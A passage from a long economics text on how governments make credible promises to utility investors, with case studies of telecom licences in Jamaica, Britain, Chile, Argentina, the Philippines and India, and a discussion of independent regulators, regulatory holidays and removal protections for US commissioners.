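Each party is tempted to stop cooperating when it is in power, because it can reduce its loss from 9 to 0 that year. If the other party then stops cooperating permanently, the average loss rises from 9 to 18 in every later year. A party will therefore cooperate if it values next year at least half as much as this year. But this assumes that the parties alternate in power. A party that expects to govern nine years out of ten would lose only 3.6 a year on average without cooperation, so it has no reason to cooperate.

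Spiller and Tommasi list other conditions that make political cooperation easier. Cooperation is easier when few politicians have a say, when the same people expect to deal with one another for years, and when everyone can see who has broken the bargain. It is also easier when courts or a professional civil service can enforce the bargain, when there is a settled place to negotiate, such as a strong legislature, and when politicians would gain little from a sudden breach. Some of these conditions conflict with Levy and Spiller's account of durable laws. A law is harder to repeal when many bodies can block a change, but those bodies also find it harder to agree on an update. A country with divided power may therefore keep an old promise to investors but struggle to replace it with a better one.

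### How much five cases can show

The theory is easy to fit to an outcome that is already known. A researcher may blame weak informal norms for a country's failure to attract investment, though she might have credited the same norms if investment had boomed. To avoid this, she would have to rate the country's endowment before looking at investment. That is feasible for features of written institutions, such as the number of legislative chambers, but much harder for norms or the balance of social interests. Spiller and Tommasi say that identifying the relevant features takes "immersion in the 'micro-detail' of politics".

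Five countries are also too few for much comparison. Even if each element of the endowment could only be strong or weak, there would be 32 possible combinations, and Levy and Spiller's cases can cover at most five. Comparing different periods in one country helps, because much of the endowment stays the same. In Jamaica, licences issued under a 1966 law failed to restrain regulators, while those issued before that law and after the 1988 privatization were much more effective. This supports the claim that the details of a licence matter, but it cannot show what would happen in a country with different courts.

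Researchers therefore turned to statistics covering many countries. Bergara, Henisz and Spiller wrote *Political Institutions and Electric Utility Investment* when foreign investment was growing quickly. Between 1989 and 1992, the infrastructure assets of American companies' foreign affiliates grew by 153%, and infrastructure rose from 1.6% to 3.0% of the affiliates' total assets, though it had been 22% in 1940. Bergara and his coauthors warned that companies needed to weigh the risks carefully, because some of the developing countries reopening to foreign investors had expropriated earlier investments. They thought the way companies judged political risk had changed little since the 1960s.

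Henisz (2002), in *The Institutional Environment for Infrastructure Investment*, studied more than 100 countries over about two centuries. He built an index of how hard it is to change policy in each country, without using any data on investment. He started by counting the bodies that could veto a change, which were the executive and up to two legislative chambers, and assumed that their preferences and the existing policy fell at random along a line. In the simplest version of this model, n bodies can agree on a change only if they all want to move policy in the same direction. The chance that they cannot is

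1 − 2/(n + 1)

The score is 0 for a single ruler, 1/3 for two bodies and 1/2 for three. Henisz then lowered it where the same party controlled several bodies, and adjusted it for divisions within each chamber.

He used the index, along with the country's region, whether it was a colony, and how long the technology had existed, to predict when each country would get its first telephones and its first electricity supply. The index was statistically significant at the 1% level for both technologies. The model correctly classified 93.4% of the years before adoption and 93.6% of adopting years for telephones, and 89.1% and 92.5% for electricity. These rates are for the whole model, and region and the passage of time would predict many of the dates without political data. But adding the index improved the predictions substantially.

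Henisz could not rule out that wealth explains the link between political constraints and first adoption, since rich countries may have both adopted telephones early and had more divided governments. His data included 6,901 country-years without telephones and 5,754 without electricity, but fewer than 300 of these had economic data. His evidence on investment over the whole period is stronger. He reports that its link with political constraints remains after controlling for lasting differences between countries and for their economic conditions.

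The effect of political constraints on investment may also depend on who uses the electricity. Henisz cites research in which these constraints increased electricity investment only where industrial users had substantial political influence. *Interest Groups, Veto Points, and Electricity Infrastructure Deployment*, which covers state-owned electric companies in 78 countries from 1970 to 1994, also finds that political institutions and interest group pressure jointly affect how fast companies build. Both findings fit Levy and Spiller's account, which includes social interests in a country's institutional endowment. They also make investment a less obvious measure of success, because a state-owned company under political pressure may build power stations that nobody needs.

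Henisz left courts out of the index because he lacked data on them for such a long period. The index should therefore give a low score to a country like Britain, where one party usually controls Parliament, even though British courts enforce licences. So the results support the idea that divided power encourages investment, but they do not test whether a country without divided power can encourage it just as well with contracts. That test would require data on how courts treat licences and what the licences contain, across many countries and several changes of government.

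## Telecom licences and laws in practice

In Jamaica and Britain, one party usually controls Parliament, so both governments put their promises to telephone investors into licences. The two countries are therefore close to a test of whether a contract can protect investors where power is not divided. Chile relied on a statute and Argentina mostly on decrees. In the Philippines, the main telephone company relied on its political friends.

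### Jamaica's first two licences

In 1945, under British rule, the Jamaica Telephone Company received a licence that guaranteed it a minimum return. Temporary boards heard its requests for higher prices, and the company could go to court if the government ignored the licence. Spiller describes modest but continued growth under these terms.

Jamaica became independent in 1962 and replaced the telephone company's licence in 1966. The new licence set a maximum return instead of a minimum and required the owners to transfer the company to Jamaicans by 1971. It left prices to a permanent commission, where interest groups had a right to be heard. Continental Telephone bought the company in 1967, accepting these terms and the existing prices, and committed to a specific expansion plan without any assurance of what it would earn.

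The commission was independent of ministers, but the licence contained so few rules for setting prices that a court had almost nothing to enforce. The company's real return on shareholders' money was 3% in 1973 and zero in 1975. The commission let the real price of local calls rise by about a third in 1974, but this did not restore the company's profits. In 1975 the owners sold the company to the government, which abolished the commission and gave its work to a ministry.

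Under the ministry, the company lost money in 1977, and the number of lines barely grew between 1976 and 1980. So the commission was probably only part of the problem, since ministers were also tempted to keep prices low.

### The 1988 licences

In 1987 Jamaica's government combined its domestic and international telephone companies into Telecommunications of Jamaica, a joint venture with the British company Cable & Wireless. The licences it issued in 1988 ran for 25 years, with an option for 25 more. They entitled the company to an after-tax profit of 17.5% to 20% of shareholders' equity, with assets revalued each year. If the minister refused a price increase, an arbitrator had to set prices that brought profits into that range. The government could not disallow any investment. The company could challenge a breach in Jamaica's Supreme Court and appeal to the Privy Council in London.

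With equity of 1,000, the company was therefore entitled to at least 175 a year, however efficiently it operated. Spiller and Sampson (1993), in *Regulation, institutions and commitment*, call the arrangement a "second-best" answer to the government's difficulty in binding itself. The arrangement was also designed to keep local voters from noticing the cost. Under an informal understanding, the company froze domestic call prices and paid for the network's expansion with revenue from international calls. Domestic calls became about 40% cheaper in real terms between 1988 and 1991.

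The government changed soon after the promise was made. Michael Manley, who had been prime minister when the state took over the telephone company in 1975, returned to office in 1989. He did not change the licences, and he sold the government's remaining 40% of the company, almost all of it to Cable & Wireless, which ended up with 79%.

Between 1987 and 1991 the company's fixed assets grew by 87% in real terms and its lines by 38%. Japan helped to pay for this with a loan, agreed in 1988, of 9,059 million yen over 30 years at 3.75%, according to JICA, the Japanese aid agency. Spiller puts the loan at $62 million, while the domestic company invested about $230 million in three years, so most of the money came from elsewhere. High profits alone do not explain the investment. The two companies were already earning 16% to 18% on equity in the mid-1980s, but the international one had let cash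 pile up until its working capital exceeded its fixed assets. After 1988 the merged company spent most of its operating profits on the network.

Spiller also looked for signs of investors' confidence in the share price. He assumed that the company would earn 17.5% on equity every year, pay shareholders 4% of equity and keep the rest. After 25 years shareholders would receive the accumulated equity. If K₀ is equity per share at the start and δ is the discount rate, the share is worth

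P = Σ dₜ/(1 + δ)ᵗ + K₂₅/(1 + δ)²⁵

where dₜ = 0.04 × Kₜ₋₁ and Kₜ = 1.175 × Kₜ₋₁ − dₜ. At a discount rate of 19%, about the real interest rate on Jamaican bank loans in 1988, the formula gives 21 US cents. The shares traded at around 20 cents for most of the next three years, which suggests that investors expected the licence to last.

But the result depends heavily on the discount rate. At 15%, a share would have been worth 37 cents if the licence lasted, so a price of 20 cents would mean that investors expected to lose almost half of that value.

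### How Jamaica's monopoly came apart

Spiller had thought that two features, the high return and the long monopoly, might tempt a later government to renegotiate. The monopoly turned out to be the weaker of the two. Stirton and Lodge (2002), in *Embedding Regulatory Autonomy*, point out that the government had granted it mainly under a telephone law of 1893, which covered local wired service and did not mention international calls, data or the sale of telephones. In November 1990, to get a good price for the government's last shares, Manley promised in a letter to amend the law. A bill followed in 1993 that would have reserved all telecommunications into, out of and through Jamaica for the company, but it met so much hostility that the government shelved it.

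Competitors then began to enter peripheral markets. A new competition authority opened the market in telephone equipment and helped internet providers connect to the network. In 1998 a reforming minister, Philip Paulwell, issued five licences for satellite links, and some holders used them to carry international calls that bypassed Cable & Wireless. The company sued. The Attorney General argued that the government had acted unconstitutionally when it granted the 1988 licences, so the state was disputing the validity of its own promise. The case ended without a ruling, so it is unknown whether the courts would have upheld the monopoly.

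American telephone companies had been paying Cable & Wireless 57.5 cents a minute to deliver calls to Jamaica. In 1997 the U.S. regulator ordered them to pay no more than 19 cents by January 2001. Because the company was guaranteed a return, this loss became a problem for Jamaican politicians. For example, a company entitled to a profit of 175 might earn 200 on international calls and lose 25 on local ones. If its international profits fall to 80, local service has to go from losing 25 to earning 95, and local customers have to pay the difference.

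In September 1999 the company agreed to give up its monopoly in three phases over three years, instead of keeping it until 2013. It also promised 217,000 new lines. Lodge and Stirton (2002), in *Globalisation and Regulatory Autonomy in Small Developing States*, show that it got a lot in return. The agreement contained detailed instructions for drafting the new telecommunications law, which restricted the satellite operators who had been bypassing the company's network. The regulator's rules would need Parliament's approval, which made it harder for the regulator to speed up competition. The company also had reason to settle because its London headquarters was losing interest in household telephone service and wanted to concentrate on business customers. The government had negotiated directly with London rather than with the local managers, who opposed any opening of the market.

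CWJ continued to make claims under the return clause after the monopoly agreement ended. The Office of Utilities Regulation's *Evaluation of CWJ's Tariff Application 2000/2001 and Recommendations* (2000) records that the company asked for seven-twelfths of the extra revenue it would need to earn 17.5%. The company expected this to produce a 14.75% return for the year and reserved its right to the rest.

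Stirton and Lodge conclude that Levy and Spiller relied too heavily on the licence as a contract, since the company could not use the courts to keep rivals out. They consider the defence that Jamaica's institutions had changed by 2000, when new agencies could do what only a contract could do before. But institutions that can change that much in about six years are a poor basis for designing a 25-year promise. Their criticism is convincing on the monopoly, where the licence had a weak legal basis, but less so on prices and investment, where the licence held for more than a decade and the company built what the government wanted. An investor who put in 100 in 1988 and took out 17.5 a year would have recovered the money by 1999 and earned more than 10% a year. Discounted at the 19% that Jamaican investors may have required, the same payments would have been worth only 79 in 1988.

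### Britain's licences and the windfall tax

Britain sold just over half of British Telecom (BT) in 1984. BT's licence capped the average increase in its main prices at inflation minus X percentage points, with X initially set at 3. To change the licence, the regulator first had to ask for BT's consent. If BT refused, he could ask the Monopolies and Mergers Commission, the predecessor of the Competition Commission, to investigate. He could impose a change only if the commission found that the existing terms were harming the public interest and that changing the licence could fix this.

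Several public bodies could therefore obstruct a hostile minister who wanted to change BT's prices. Spiller and Vogelsang (1994), in *Regulation, Institutions, and Commitment in the British Telecommunications Sector*, add that ministers by custom made major licence changes only when the regulator recommended them. They describe these safeguards as individually weak but mutually reinforcing. British courts also enforced contracts, and the government had sold the shares to a wide range of investors. Investment rose sharply after the sale.

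Even so, the price cap got tighter. X rose from 3 to 4.5 in 1989, 6.25 in 1991 and 7.5 in 1993. At 3% inflation, the original cap would have let BT hold its prices level, while the 1993 cap would have required it to cut them by 4.5% a year. Spiller and Vogelsang interpret the tightening mainly as a response to growing competition and falling costs. BT's acceptance of each change supports this, since it could have insisted on an investigation. But a company may also consent because it expects to do worse if it refuses. In 1995 BT rejected the regulator's terms on who should pay when customers kept their numbers after switching company, and the commission decided largely against BT.

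The Conservatives governed throughout these years, so the promise had not yet faced a change of party. Spiller thought the government might have sold most of its remaining BT shares shortly before the 1992 election in case Labour won. Labour did win in 1997, and it left the licences in place and taxed the companies instead. Its *windfall tax*, a single charge on the privatized utilities, raised about £5.2 billion, of which BT paid £510 million. For a typical company the charge was

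tax = 23% × (9 × average yearly profit − price at privatization)

where the profit was the after-tax average over the company's first four years in private hands. If the government had sold a company for 1,000 and it then earned 160 a year, the formula valued it at 1,440 and the tax came to about 101.

Labour justified its 1997 windfall tax on the privatised utilities by arguing that the Conservatives had sold the companies too cheaply and regulated them too lightly. A company could do nothing to reduce its bill, because the tax was based on profits from past years. The tax therefore gave companies no reason to invest less, provided they believed it would not be repeated. But it fell on whoever held the shares in 1997, and many of those who had made the early gains had already sold.

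The licence set out a procedure for changing prices, and that procedure remained in place after the election. The licence did not cover taxes, and no British licence could have stopped Parliament from imposing a new tax. Where licences cannot prevent new taxes, investors can protect the terms of a bargain better than its total value. Britain abolished individual telecom licences in 2003 under new European rules and gave companies a right of appeal to a specialist tribunal.

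### Chile's pricing law

Chile wrote its method for setting telephone prices into a statute. According to Galal and Nauriyal (1995), in *Regulation of Telecom in Developing Countries*, officials estimated every five years what each service would cost an efficient company, then adjusted the resulting prices so that the real company could earn a fair return on its revalued assets. Between reviews, prices rose with inflation. If an efficient company could provide a service for 140, a real company that spent 160 lost 20, while one that reduced its costs to 130 kept 10 until the next review.

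Because the efficient company is imaginary, a government could hold up investors by underestimating that company's costs. The statute dealt with this by sending price disputes to three arbitrators. The company and the regulator each chose one and jointly chose the third. Disputes over new competitors went to the competition authorities, and from there to the Supreme Court.

Galal and Nauriyal attribute the law's credibility partly to Chile's divided legislature, in which presidents rarely had a majority. However, Chile adopted these rules in the 1980s under a military dictatorship that could have changed them at will, so at first the division of power protected investors only against what a later elected government might do. An elected government took office in 1990 and kept the system. It also had less reason to object to the rules than Jamaica's government did, because Chile's rules required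 a new review of costs every five years and did not reserve the market for one company. Chile still uses reviews of this kind to set the fees telephone companies charge to connect each other's calls.

### Argentina's shifting terms

Argentina changed its terms before, during and after the sale of its state telephone company. In April 1990 it offered buyers a 16% return on assets for two years, followed by price caps. The official in charge of the company said that 16% was a ceiling, although bidders might reasonably have taken it for a promise. The government created the regulator on June 22, four days before it chose the winning bids. The regulator could disallow spending, and companies could appeal its decisions only to the government. Seven groups had qualified to bid, but only three did.

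After a political row over high profits, the government replaced the 16% return that autumn with monthly price rises equal to 60% of inflation plus 40% of the increase in the exchange rate. It kept the companies' obligations to improve service. To compensate the companies, it raised charges by more than 42% just before the transfer and let them keep the money customers had been paying as a 31.5% telephone tax.

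The new owners took over on November 8, 1990. On April 1, 1991, a law meant to end high inflation banned price indexation throughout the economy. The economy minister denied that this broke any contract. The government then asked for a price cut of about 10%, and the companies agreed to 5%. In November they asked for an average increase of 28% under the original formula and received 1.3%, along with a new commitment to set prices in dollars and index them to American inflation. An emergency law ended that commitment in 2002.

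The president who had sold the telephone companies also broke the first promise. He did so to fight inflation and was not targeting the companies, but their investors still lost the formula. Spiller thought the government had missed its chance to pass a lasting law while its party had unusual control of Congress.

### Political ties in the Philippines

The Philippine Long Distance Telephone Company (PLDT) was private for decades and owned about 94% of the country's telephones. A Supreme Court ruling capped its return on assets at 12%. Nothing guaranteed that it would earn 12%, and the cap made no allowance for inflation. If assets stay on the books at their original cost and inflation is 10%, a return of 12% is worth less than 2% in real terms.

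PLDT had a right to appeal to the courts, but the rules were too vague to give it much of a case. Between 1972 and 1986, the president could also remove any judge, so a ruling against the government would hold only if he was willing to accept it. His successor had no duty to honour any understanding he had reached. Galal and Nauriyal report that PLDT protected itself by cultivating political allies.

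A company has to renew this kind of protection whenever the government changes. PLDT did so after President Ferdinand Marcos fell in 1986, when relatives of his successor, Corazon Aquino, ran the company. It did less well under the next president, Fidel Ramos, who in 1993 ordered it to connect its network with competitors'. The order was good for customers, who had faced some of the longest waits for a telephone in the world.

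### Did stronger promises bring more investment?

Galal and Nauriyal compared seven developing countries before and after they reformed telephone regulation. These are their figures for five of the countries, with yearly averages from the early 1980s to the early 1990s.

| Country | Main support for the promise | Growth in lines, before and after | Investment, before and after (millions of 1987 dollars) |
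|---|---|---|---|
| Chile | Statute | 7.5%, 14.3% | 48, 238 |
| Jamaica | Licence | 6.2%, 18.8% | 27, 97 |
| Argentina | Decrees | 5.3%, 9.4% | 525, 649 |
| Mexico | The government's concern for its reputation | 7.0%, 12.8% | 541, 1,752 |
| Philippines | Political ties | 7.2%, 4.9% | 274, 192 |

The two countries with the firmest legal promises did very well, and the Philippines did badly. Galal and Nauriyal see this as evidence that commitment brings investment. But investment more than tripled in Mexico, where a president with a majority in Congress could have changed the rules, though the country was about to join a free-trade agreement with the United States and Canada. Investment also rose in Argentina, which had already broken its promise, though investors there had started with very high prices. The figures for Argentina cover only two years after the sale, too few to tell whether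 investors would keep building.

The Jamaican growth rate also looks too high. Spiller's count of lines gives growth of less than 9% a year between 1987 and 1991, so the network would have had to grow by about 60% in the next year for the average to reach 18.8% by 1992. Jamaica's investment figures are more consistent across the two sources. But as the company invested, the number of lines per employee fell from 35 to 26, as one might expect when a company earns its return whatever it spends.

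### India and Vodafone Idea

A licence can also ruin a company when a court enforces it as written. In 1999 Indian telephone companies switched from paying fixed licence fees to paying the government a share of their "adjusted gross revenue". The companies thought this meant revenue from telecom services, but the government included other income, such as rent and interest. The two sides argued for well over a decade while the companies built their networks. In October 2019 India's Supreme Court sided with the government and ordered the companies to pay the arrears.

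Only about a quarter of the industry's bill for licence fees was the fees themselves, and the rest was interest and penalties. At 14% a year, an unpaid fee grows about sevenfold in fifteen years, so a modest disagreement about a definition had become a debt that could close a company. The government calculated that Vodafone Idea, one of the three large private operators, owed about 580 billion rupees, while the company calculated about 215 billion.

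The government had won its claim, but collecting it would have driven a competitor out of the market and perhaps lost the government most of the money. In 2021 it postponed payments and let companies convert some of what they owed into shares. In February 2023 it took about a third of Vodafone Idea in exchange for 161 billion rupees of interest it was owed. In April 2025 it converted another 369.5 billion rupees, owed for radio spectrum, which raised its stake to about 49%. The private owners kept control of management. At the end of 2025 the government froze a remaining debt of about 877 billion rupees pending a review, and put off most of the payments until the 2030s.

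The state became the largest shareholder through a dispute over one phrase in a licence, after the company had sunk its money into the network. This was not a seizure, because the company had asked for relief and the state's shares were part of it. A clear definition of that phrase in 1999 would have protected the company better than many more guarantees.

### Rigid terms and renegotiation

Jamaica's licence, Chile's statute and Britain's licences all survived the first change of party or regime that tested them. In each case someone outside the government had a say in changing the terms or settling a dispute. Argentina's decrees lacked this protection and failed under the government that had issued them. In the Philippines, PLDT kept its position as long as it could find new allies.

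The promises that lasted longest included a way to revise them. Chile recalculated prices every five years, and Britain could tighten BT's price cap without breaking its licence. Jamaica had arbitration over prices but no procedure for shortening the monopoly, so when satellite links and internet calls arrived, the government had to pressure the company into agreeing to a shorter one. A clause that let an independent body open new services to competition, with compensation for the company, might have avoided the lawsuits.

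Rigidity alone does not explain why the licence failed. The cut in American payments would have damaged any system that used international calls to pay for local ones, and the monopoly also had a weak legal basis. Jamaica could hardly have offered investors a flexible licence in 1988, since its last one had ended with the state owning the company. The rigid terms probably brought the investment forward and made the later renegotiation harder. That may be a reasonable trade-off for a country with a poor record with investors, especially if the network is built before the terms become unbearable.

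## Independent regulators and access to telecom networks

Britain, Chile and Jamaica let outsiders settle some disputes over telephone regulation. Many governments have gone further and handed pricing to an independent regulator, an agency that ministers may appoint but cannot direct. Castaneda, Jamison and Phillips (2014), in *Considerations for the Design and Transformation of Regulatory Systems*, explain that such an agency is not sovereign. It follows the law rather than day-to-day political wishes and keeps its distance from politicians, companies and customers.

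### Why a government gives up control over prices

Independent regulators are usually compared to central banks. A government that sets interest rates is tempted to cut them before an election, because cheap credit creates jobs quickly but raises prices only later. Workers and lenders who expect this ask for higher wages and interest in advance, so the country gets inflation without the extra jobs. In 1985 the economist Kenneth Rogoff proposed giving the decision to someone who dislikes inflation more than the government does. Lim and Yurukoglu's simulations of conservative utility commissions are based on a similar idea.

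Choosing a regulator for her preferences works less well for setting network prices than for central banking. In the earlier example, investors need revenue of 160 a year, the owner keeps running the network for anything above 80, and customers value the service at 180. Suppose demand does not depend on price and the regulator values a dollar for investors as much as 90 cents for customers. She then considers every dollar cut from revenue a gain, so she cuts revenue to 80. If she values it as much as $1.10 for customers, she raises revenue to 180. No weight on investors' income leads her to choose 160. In central banking, each extra point of inflation does more damage than the last, so a slightly stricter banker chooses slightly lower inflation. A utility regulator also needs an instruction, such as to allow a 10% return on prudent investment, and a reason to follow it.

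That instruction is harder to check than an inflation target, because the return shareholders need is only an estimate. A regulator who deals with just a few companies may also be easier to capture than a central bank.

A government may also want to restrict its successors. Gilardi (2005), in *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Capitalism*, draws on the political scientist Terry Moe, who compared control of policy to property that passes to the winner of an election without compensation for the loser. A government that expects to lose power for a long time has good reason to prevent its opponents from controlling prices, but it has less reason if it expects to return within a few years, because the restrictions would then apply to it too.

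Expertise matters as well. Castaneda and colleagues describe how early American politicians set utility prices themselves, and how utilities often out-negotiated them. In at least one case, a company's profits were so high that it was embarrassed into charging less than the politicians had agreed to.

### What independence consists of

An agency's independence depends on several legal protections, and a determined government can get round each of them.

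| Protection | What it prevents | How a government can get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed terms that end in different years | A new government replacing every regulator at once | Wait for vacancies, or leave seats empty |
| Removal only for cause | Firing a regulator over an unpopular decision | Accuse her of misconduct |
| Own funding, often a fee on the companies | Cutting the budget as punishment | Cap the fee or staff salaries |
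| A bounded mandate | Ministers, or the regulator herself, pursuing other aims | Amend the law |
| Appeal to courts | Decisions that ignore the law or the evidence | Change the law after losing |

Suppose a government wants to cut the network's revenue from 160 to 80 a year and will be in office for four years. If it can fire regulators, it can make the cut immediately, and investors lose 80 a year for four years, worth about 254 at a 10% discount rate. If there are instead five commissioners, all loyal to the promise not to cut, and one seat opens at the end of each year, the government has a majority only in its last year. Investors then lose 80 in that year, worth about 55 at the same discount rate, provided the next government restores the price. Staggered terms can therefore protect investors well against a short-lived government, but they only delay the cut if the government keeps winning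 elections.

Spiller warned that a regulator's independence protects nobody if its mandate is vague. Jamaica's 1966 commission, for example, was independent of ministers but had few rules that a court could enforce. Independence can even make this problem worse, because a minister who wants new investment cannot overrule a commission that prefers low bills. A minister also cannot protect customers from a commission that favours the company.

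An agency also cannot protect investors from decisions it does not make, such as Britain's windfall tax of 1997. Castaneda and colleagues report that some foreign investors left the British power sector soon after the tax.

Small countries can share a regulator. Five Caribbean states, including Grenada and Saint Lucia, have a common telecommunications authority alongside their national regulators. A politician in one country has little influence over a body that serves five, and the countries can split the cost of specialists. Castaneda and colleagues caution that a shared body may be harder to hold to account and may attend mostly to the problems of a few members.

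### Do independent regulators bring more investment?

In a 2006 article in the *World Bank Economic Review*, John Cubbin and Jon Stern studied whether independent regulators affected electricity generation in 28 developing countries between 1980 and 2001. They gave each country a point for each of four features: a law on electricity regulation, a regulator separate from the ministry, funding from licence fees, and freedom to pay staff more than civil servants earn. Generating capacity per person rose with the score, even after they adjusted for privatization and competition. The effect kept growing for at least ten years. In the long run, a country with all four features had very roughly a fifth more capacity than it would have had with none.

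Countries choose whether to create a regulator, so the agencies may not have caused the extra investment. Cubbin and Stern compared each country with itself over time, which removes the effect of lasting differences such as better courts. They also looked for signs that growing capacity had led countries to create regulators, and found none. But a reforming government might create an agency and take other steps to welcome investors in the same year, and the estimated effect of the agency would then include the effect of those steps. The effect grew slowly, as one would expect if regulators gradually earn a reputation, but it could also have grown because reforming countries kept improving in other respects.

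Carlo Cambini and Laura Rondi studied 80 utilities listed on European stock exchanges, using data from 1994 to 2004. They found that companies invested more when an independent agency regulated them, and that political interference weakened this effect. Because governments choose whether to create such an agency, they used features of each country's politics to predict whether it would have one, then estimated how investment varied with that prediction. This method works only if those features affect investment only through the agency. Henisz's work on political constraints gives some reason to doubt that, since he found that divided political power encourages investment directly.

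Gilardi estimated what made governments more likely to create an independent agency in a given year, using data on 119 regulators in 17 European countries from about 1950 to 2002. The data covered four economic fields, such as telecommunications and electricity, and three social ones, such as food safety. His explanation includes privatization and the opening of markets. Both could change investment without any agency, which makes an agency's own effect on investment harder to isolate. He expected agencies to matter less where many political bodies can block a change in policy, since those bodies already make promises harder to break.

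Gilardi also found that governments acted under pressure from the European Union and copied one another. A 1997 directive required states that kept a large stake in a telephone company to separate its ownership from its regulation. In 1999 this applied to at least eight of the fifteen member states, which still owned a majority of their main company. Agencies created because of a directive are better evidence of what agencies do than those countries set up on their own initiative, since the decision had less to do with a country's own investment prospects. But Gilardi thinks governments often copied the form for its symbolic value, and an agency created for that reason may have little influence on prices.

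Together, these studies make it likely that independence helps, but the size of the effect is uncertain. They also rely heavily on an agency's legal status, which may not reflect how ministers treat the agency.

### When the regulator makes an investor share

A telephone regulator can hold up an investor by ordering the company to lease its network to rivals at a low price, even if the company's retail prices stay the same. The rivals then use the company's own lines to compete for its customers.

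Requiring a former monopoly to lease its copper lines to competitors has obvious benefits when nobody could afford to duplicate them. But a company can decide not to build a new fibre network, and since *Verizon v. FCC*, American companies cannot count on lease prices that cover what they spend building one.

Suppose a fibre network costs 1,000 and investors need a 10% return, or 100 a year. Customers are equally likely to want it or not. If they do, it earns 200 a year above its running costs, and otherwise it earns 50. The average is 125, so investors will build. Now suppose that if the network succeeds, the regulator lowers the prices rivals pay to lease its lines until it earns only 100 a year. If it fails, she cannot raise its earnings, because rivals won't pay more for lines than customers will pay for the service. The average falls to 75, and nobody builds. The regulator may sincerely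 think 10% is fair, because she sets the price after the network has succeeded, when the risk is over.

In *Regulation and Investment in Network Industries* (2012), Michał Grajek and Lars-Hendrik Röller tested whether European regulators behaved like this. They used about ten years of data on more than 70 fixed-line companies in 20 countries, and an index of how strictly each country regulated access. Strict rules may discourage investment, but regulators may also tighten the rules after companies invest, and in a simple comparison of regulation and investment these effects would partly cancel out. Grajek and Röller therefore estimated the two effects together, and allowed for the former monopolies and their rivals responding to each other's investment.

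"Regulation and Investment in Network Industries: Evidence from European Telecoms" (Grajek and Röller, 2012) found that stricter access rules reduced investment by both the former monopolies and individual rivals, which had less reason to build lines they could rent. It also found that regulators extended access when the former monopolies invested more, which it describes as a commitment problem.

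Regulators could have extended access for reasons other than exploiting investors. A larger network is more useful to share, and its owner may have more market power. European law was also pushing countries to open their networks during these years, so national regulators did not fully control the timing. Investors lose the same money whatever the motive, but the remedy differs, because restraining a regulator does not help if the EU rules it follows are what need to change. Most of the networks in the data were copper, so the results are only indirect evidence about fibre.

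### Regulatory holidays

A *regulatory holiday* is a promise to leave a new network free of access rules or price controls for a fixed period. In the fibre example, a successful network earns the company 200 a year during the holiday and 100 a year afterwards, while a failed one earns it 50 a year throughout.

| Length of the holiday | Average value of a network that costs 1,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 750 |
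| 3 years | 874 |
| 7.3 years | 1,000 |
| 10 years | 1,057 |
| Permanent | 1,250 |

A holiday of a little over seven years is just enough to make the investment worthwhile. To set the length, the regulator has to know the odds of success before anyone builds. If the chance of success were one in three instead of one in two, even a permanent holiday would only just be enough. A later regulator might also break the promise of a holiday. If she ended a ten-year holiday after three years, customers could gain 100 a year. Investors who had expected this would have valued the network at only 874.

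Germany tried to put such a promise into law in 2007, when it amended its telecommunications act to largely exempt "new markets" from regulation. Deutsche Telekom was building a faster broadband network and wanted to keep rivals off it. The European Commission sued, and in December 2009 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against Germany because the law restricted the discretion that EU rules gave the national regulator. The ruling protected the regulator's freedom from politicians, but it also stopped the legislature from making a firm promise to an investor.

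### Ofcom's fair bet

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, has tried to give fibre investors similar assurance through its "fair bet" principle. An investment is a fair bet if, when the company makes it, the expected return at least covers the cost of capital. Because some networks will fail, a company must be able to keep returns above the cost of capital on those that succeed. In the example, Ofcom would have to consider the chance of earning 50 before deciding that 200 was too much.

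Ofcom applied this in March 2021, when it set the rules for the next five years. It let Openreach, the BT business that owns the main national network, set its own prices for faster fibre services. It capped the price of a basic 40-megabit-per-second service, which indirectly limits the prices of the faster ones. If the basic line costs 20 a month and a customer would pay 12 more for a faster one, Openreach cannot charge that customer more than 32. Ofcom also said it did not expect to base fibre prices on costs until at least 2031. Its March 2025 proposals for the five years from April 2026 kept the same general approach.

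In May 2021 BT raised its target for full-fibre lines from 20 million homes and businesses to 25 million by the end of 2026. Ofcom's new rules probably helped, but the government had also just announced a generous tax allowance for investment, so BT's decision does not show how much investors trusted the regulator.

The fair bet is a policy that no contract obliges Ofcom to follow. British public bodies generally cannot commit in advance to how they will use a discretion that Parliament gave them, and Ofcom has to review the market every five years. But the Communications Act 2003 requires Ofcom to consider the regulated company's investment when it sets price controls. Ofcom must also have regard to the government's 2019 statement of priorities, in which the government endorsed a fair return for risky investments. If Ofcom changed course, Openreach could appeal to the Competition Appeal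 Tribunal, but since 2017 the tribunal has applied the standards of judicial review. It would consider whether Ofcom had acted lawfully and rationally, and a well-reasoned change of policy could pass that test.

Ofcom's concern for its reputation with investors may protect Openreach better than the law does. Much of Britain's fibre network is still new, and Ofcom wants companies to keep investing. Rival builders would also object to a sharp cut in Openreach's prices, because they would have to match it. Ofcom's concern and the pressure from rivals will both weaken if construction slows and the smaller builders fail or merge.

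### Removing American commissioners

In the United States, Congress gave many federal regulators fixed terms and let the president remove them only for cause. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court took away most of the value of that protection in *Trump v. Slaughter*. President Trump had fired Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, the two remaining Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. Commissioners served seven-year terms, and the law let the president remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Trump alleged none of these and told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

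The Court ruled 6–3 for Trump. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, so he must be able to fire anyone who exercises it for him. The FTC exercises that power by making binding rules, judging cases and suing companies. The Court overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), which had upheld the same protection for the same agency.

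Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in dissent that regulated companies had planned around agencies that were not wholly political. She added that long terms and seats reserved for the other party do little to protect an agency's independence when a president can fire whoever holds them. Roberts answered that the public's interest in accountable government mattered more, and that officials whom the president cannot control often become more dependent on Congress. His second point is a fair criticism of the idea that such agencies are above politics. But investors can benefit when an agency answers to both the president and Congress, if each makes it harder for the other to change prices suddenly.

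The Court did not rule on FERC, the federal energy regulator, but *Slaughtering The Independent Agency?*, an analysis on Mondaq, notes that FERC's commissioners have an identical removal clause and that FERC uses the same kinds of power. The Congressional Research Service (2026), in *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*, concludes that the president can now probably remove members of dozens of commissions at will. According to *The Supreme Court Kicks Humphrey's To The Curb*, also on Mondaq, several former FERC commissioners had asked for an exception for rate-setting agencies, arguing that rate-setting has its own history. A similar argument succeeded for the central bank.

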